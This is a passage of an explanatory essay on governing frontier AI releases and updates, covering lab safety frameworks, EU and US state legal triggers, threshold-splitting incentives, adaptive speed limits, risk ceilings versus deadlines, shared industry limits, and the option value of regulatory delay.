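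OpenAI's governance framework also requires it to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. This record remains useful after release because it sets out in advance which evidence should make staff reconsider.

A lab can also rewrite the rules it set for itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that labs may update such policies as they learn more about the risks. Being able to change a rule lets a lab correct early mistakes, but the rule hardly binds managers if they can relax it just before a launch.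 A lab could apply tighter rules immediately and looser ones only to models it has not yet started to build.

### Which updates trigger legal duties

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Act doesn't list the updates that require a new assessment. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own triggers.

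| Rule | Updates that trigger it | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A change that materially undermines the lab's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, such as new abilities from post-training | Complete a full risk assessment and update its report to regulators before releasing the change |
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | Publish a transparency report before or at release |
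| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, after amendments in 2026 | Publish a similar report before or at release |

Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Neither sets a minimum waiting period, so a lab can publish its report on launch day. The EU code comes closer to setting a condition for release, because a lab that deliberately makes a material change must finish the assessment first.

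Few of the updates described earlier would clearly trigger these duties. A new default setting or a limit on reply length rarely affects catastrophic risk. Even the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users might not have triggered them, since OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and these rules mainly concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act instead requires a new conformity assessment for any "substantial modification". But if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, which makes the rule similar to the FDA's plans.

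### Whether thresholds encourage small updates

A rule that applies only to large changes gives a lab a reason to make small ones. Suppose a lab must report any update that raises a model's success rate on dangerous tasks by five percentage points or more. The lab could raise the rate by ten points through five updates of two points each without having to report any of them.

The state laws may be open to this. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides when a model is substantially modified, so each company sets its own criteria. The public can compare a company's explanation with its releases but has no common standard to apply. Splitting up the training doesn't keep a model below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, because later training counts towards the total.

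The EU code partly solves the problem by adding a deadline. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. Because the comparison is with the last update, small changes eventually add up. OpenAI can also skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. When it releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to see whether the model needs a new report or more safeguards.

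These rules are too new for release histories to show whether labs are splitting updates to avoid them. A run of small updates would be weak evidence anyway, because a lab could choose small changes simply because they are easier to check and reverse. Stronger evidence would be a lab testing several changes together but releasing them separately, each just below the reporting threshold.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

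Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what rule a regulator should set for a company that may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. In each period, the company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back later. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately or how much of the harm the company ignores.

They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a maximum scale for each period. The company can choose any level up to the maximum without paying a tax or penalty. The regulator sets the maximum by working out how quickly it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then adjusts the maximum as evidence arrives.

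Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit. If the company has no private information, the regulator can't improve on the path it would have chosen itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path is worth. They also show that the speed limit never delivers less. The company is at least as keen on the technology as the regulator, so it will stay below the limit only if it has bad news or expects to learn something useful by waiting. In those cases the regulator does at least as well, on average, as on its own path.

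In the worked example, a staged release that limited the update to 1% of users for a month, then gave it to everyone if no fault appeared, was worth 80.6. Suppose the lab privately knows whether the update is faulty and would bear 100 of the 500 loss. It would not release a faulty update at all, which raises the value to 81.1. If the update is sound, the lab must still keep to 1% for the month because it can't prove what it knows, and the delay loses 9.9.

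A second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best guarantee which the regulator would never want to rewrite. The regulator can therefore use it without binding itself in advance. Some other rules offer the same guarantee by combining the speed limit with payments that reward the company for moving up to it. Partway through, the regulator would want to remove those payments, because without them the company is more willing to stop early.

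A lab may still need to commit to rules in advance. The regulator in the model always wants what is best for society, but what a lab's managers want may change between making the plan and launch day. The theorem is a better argument for a limit set by someone outside the lab. It also assumes that nobody can reverse the technology's spread, so it fits published weights better than a hosted model with an effective rollback.

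### Promising both safety and speed

A regulator may want to limit both danger and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a promise for each. A *risk ceiling* caps the monthly chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI), at about 1% in Gan's scenario. A *development deadline* ensures that no advance in AI arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

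Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months if a lab used all its computing power for safety research.

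The deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the same work takes over 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The regulator can keep both only if research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and in practice the threshold is somewhat higher because development also needs computing power.

Gan proposes that the lab do safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. In the scenario, the lab's computing power quadruples every year, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. The research productivity this policy requires is at most 21% above the minimum that any policy would require.

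At the lowest research productivity for which the policy meets both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers spends 7.5 months on safety first, and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

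These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It supplied the 18 months at full speed and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and the 75% comes from its worked example. Gan calls the results a scenario rather than an estimate. The more reliable finding is that nobody can guarantee both promises without knowing at least the minimum productivity of safety research.

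A similar conflict can arise for a single update. Suppose a lab promises never to ship an update with more than a 2% chance of a fault, and never to delay one by more than two months. If its tests catch half of the remaining faults each month, the chance of a fault is still 3% after two months in which they find nothing. The tests would have to catch about 60% each month for the lab to keep both promises. But unlike Gan's regulator, the lab can avoid the conflict by dropping the update and waiting for its successor.

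### Thresholds shared among labs

If all labs had to pass the same gate, each would lose less to rivals by waiting. In the earlier example, a lab that would lose 20 to a competitor during a month's delay shipped at once, because shipping was worth 40 and waiting only about 35. If the competitor had to wait too, waiting would be worth 52.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that rival labs would promise not to cross. The limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would stay within each limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

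OpenAI published perplexity scores for its own models for the first time. The scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity can't be below 1 under the textbook definition, so these scores must use another scale. Labs would need to agree on that scale and on the text the models predict before they could compare results. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

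Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair if each lab judges its own safeguards, but too strong if someone independent judges them, since Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit that moves with the evidence.

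Perplexity would also be a poor release criterion for most updates to a deployed model. It measures what a model learns in its initial training, while the typical update changes the later training, the prompt or the settings. A model can become much more flattering without getting any better at predicting text. Shared limits on perplexity would mainly affect when labs build new base models.

Anthropic has proposed a different shared rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for legislation that includes speed limits on using AI to improve AI. The company has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. A lab acting alone risks losing more to rivals with each day it waits, which could explain some of the difference.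 A fixed wait has option value only if staff use the time for tests that could stop the model's use, so the law would also need to specify what happens when a test fails.

### Should regulators wait too?

The argument for waiting can also apply to regulation. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He points out that the United States already has consumer protection law, product recalls and more than 500 federal documents relevant to AI. Delaying a new law therefore doesn't leave the technology unregulated.

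Laws are also hard to reverse. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare passing a law to making an investment, since nobody can recover the cost of making a law that turns out to be ineffective. According to an article in the National Law Review, bad laws are difficult to remove because interest groups defend existing laws and legislators protect their reputations.

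But delay can also have irreversible effects. Legislators who wait can't later recall model weights that a lab published in the meantime, or easily undo a dependence on chatbots that has formed. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that time is running out to establish safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, and that the greater risk is now waiting too long. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the form those safeguards take, and Rinehart notes that companies often seek regulation that reduces their own legal uncertainty.

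An example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A law passed now would prevent 300 units of harm if the danger is real, and do 100 units of damage over its lifetime if it is not. The expected value of passing it now is 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 100 = −20. If legislators can learn the truth by waiting a year and still prevent all the harm, the expected value of waiting is 0.2 × 300 = 60, so they should wait, as Rinehart recommends.

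If a share d of the harm becomes unavoidable during that year, waiting is worth 60(1 − d). Legislators could instead pass a law that expires after a year unless they renew it, so that an unnecessary law does only 20 in damage. This is worth 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 20 = 44, which is better than waiting if d is above about 27%. But if they wrongly renew half of the unnecessary laws for good, the temporary law is worth only 12, and d must be above 80%. The case for acting early depends as much on whether legislators will let a law expire as on how serious the danger is.

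OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends setting safeguards now and strengthening them as experience accumulates. This would preserve option value only if legislators were also willing to weaken or repeal safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary.

Some laws can produce the evidence that legislators are waiting for. The CGO's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* suggests collecting data as part of regulation when the uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A requirement to report tests and incidents delays updates very little, and legislators who wait without one may never receive that information. A law could also require labs to record, before each major release, the estimated chance of a fault and what further testing would involve. Regulators could later compare those estimates with what happened and use the results to decide whether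 a mandatory wait would be worthwhile.
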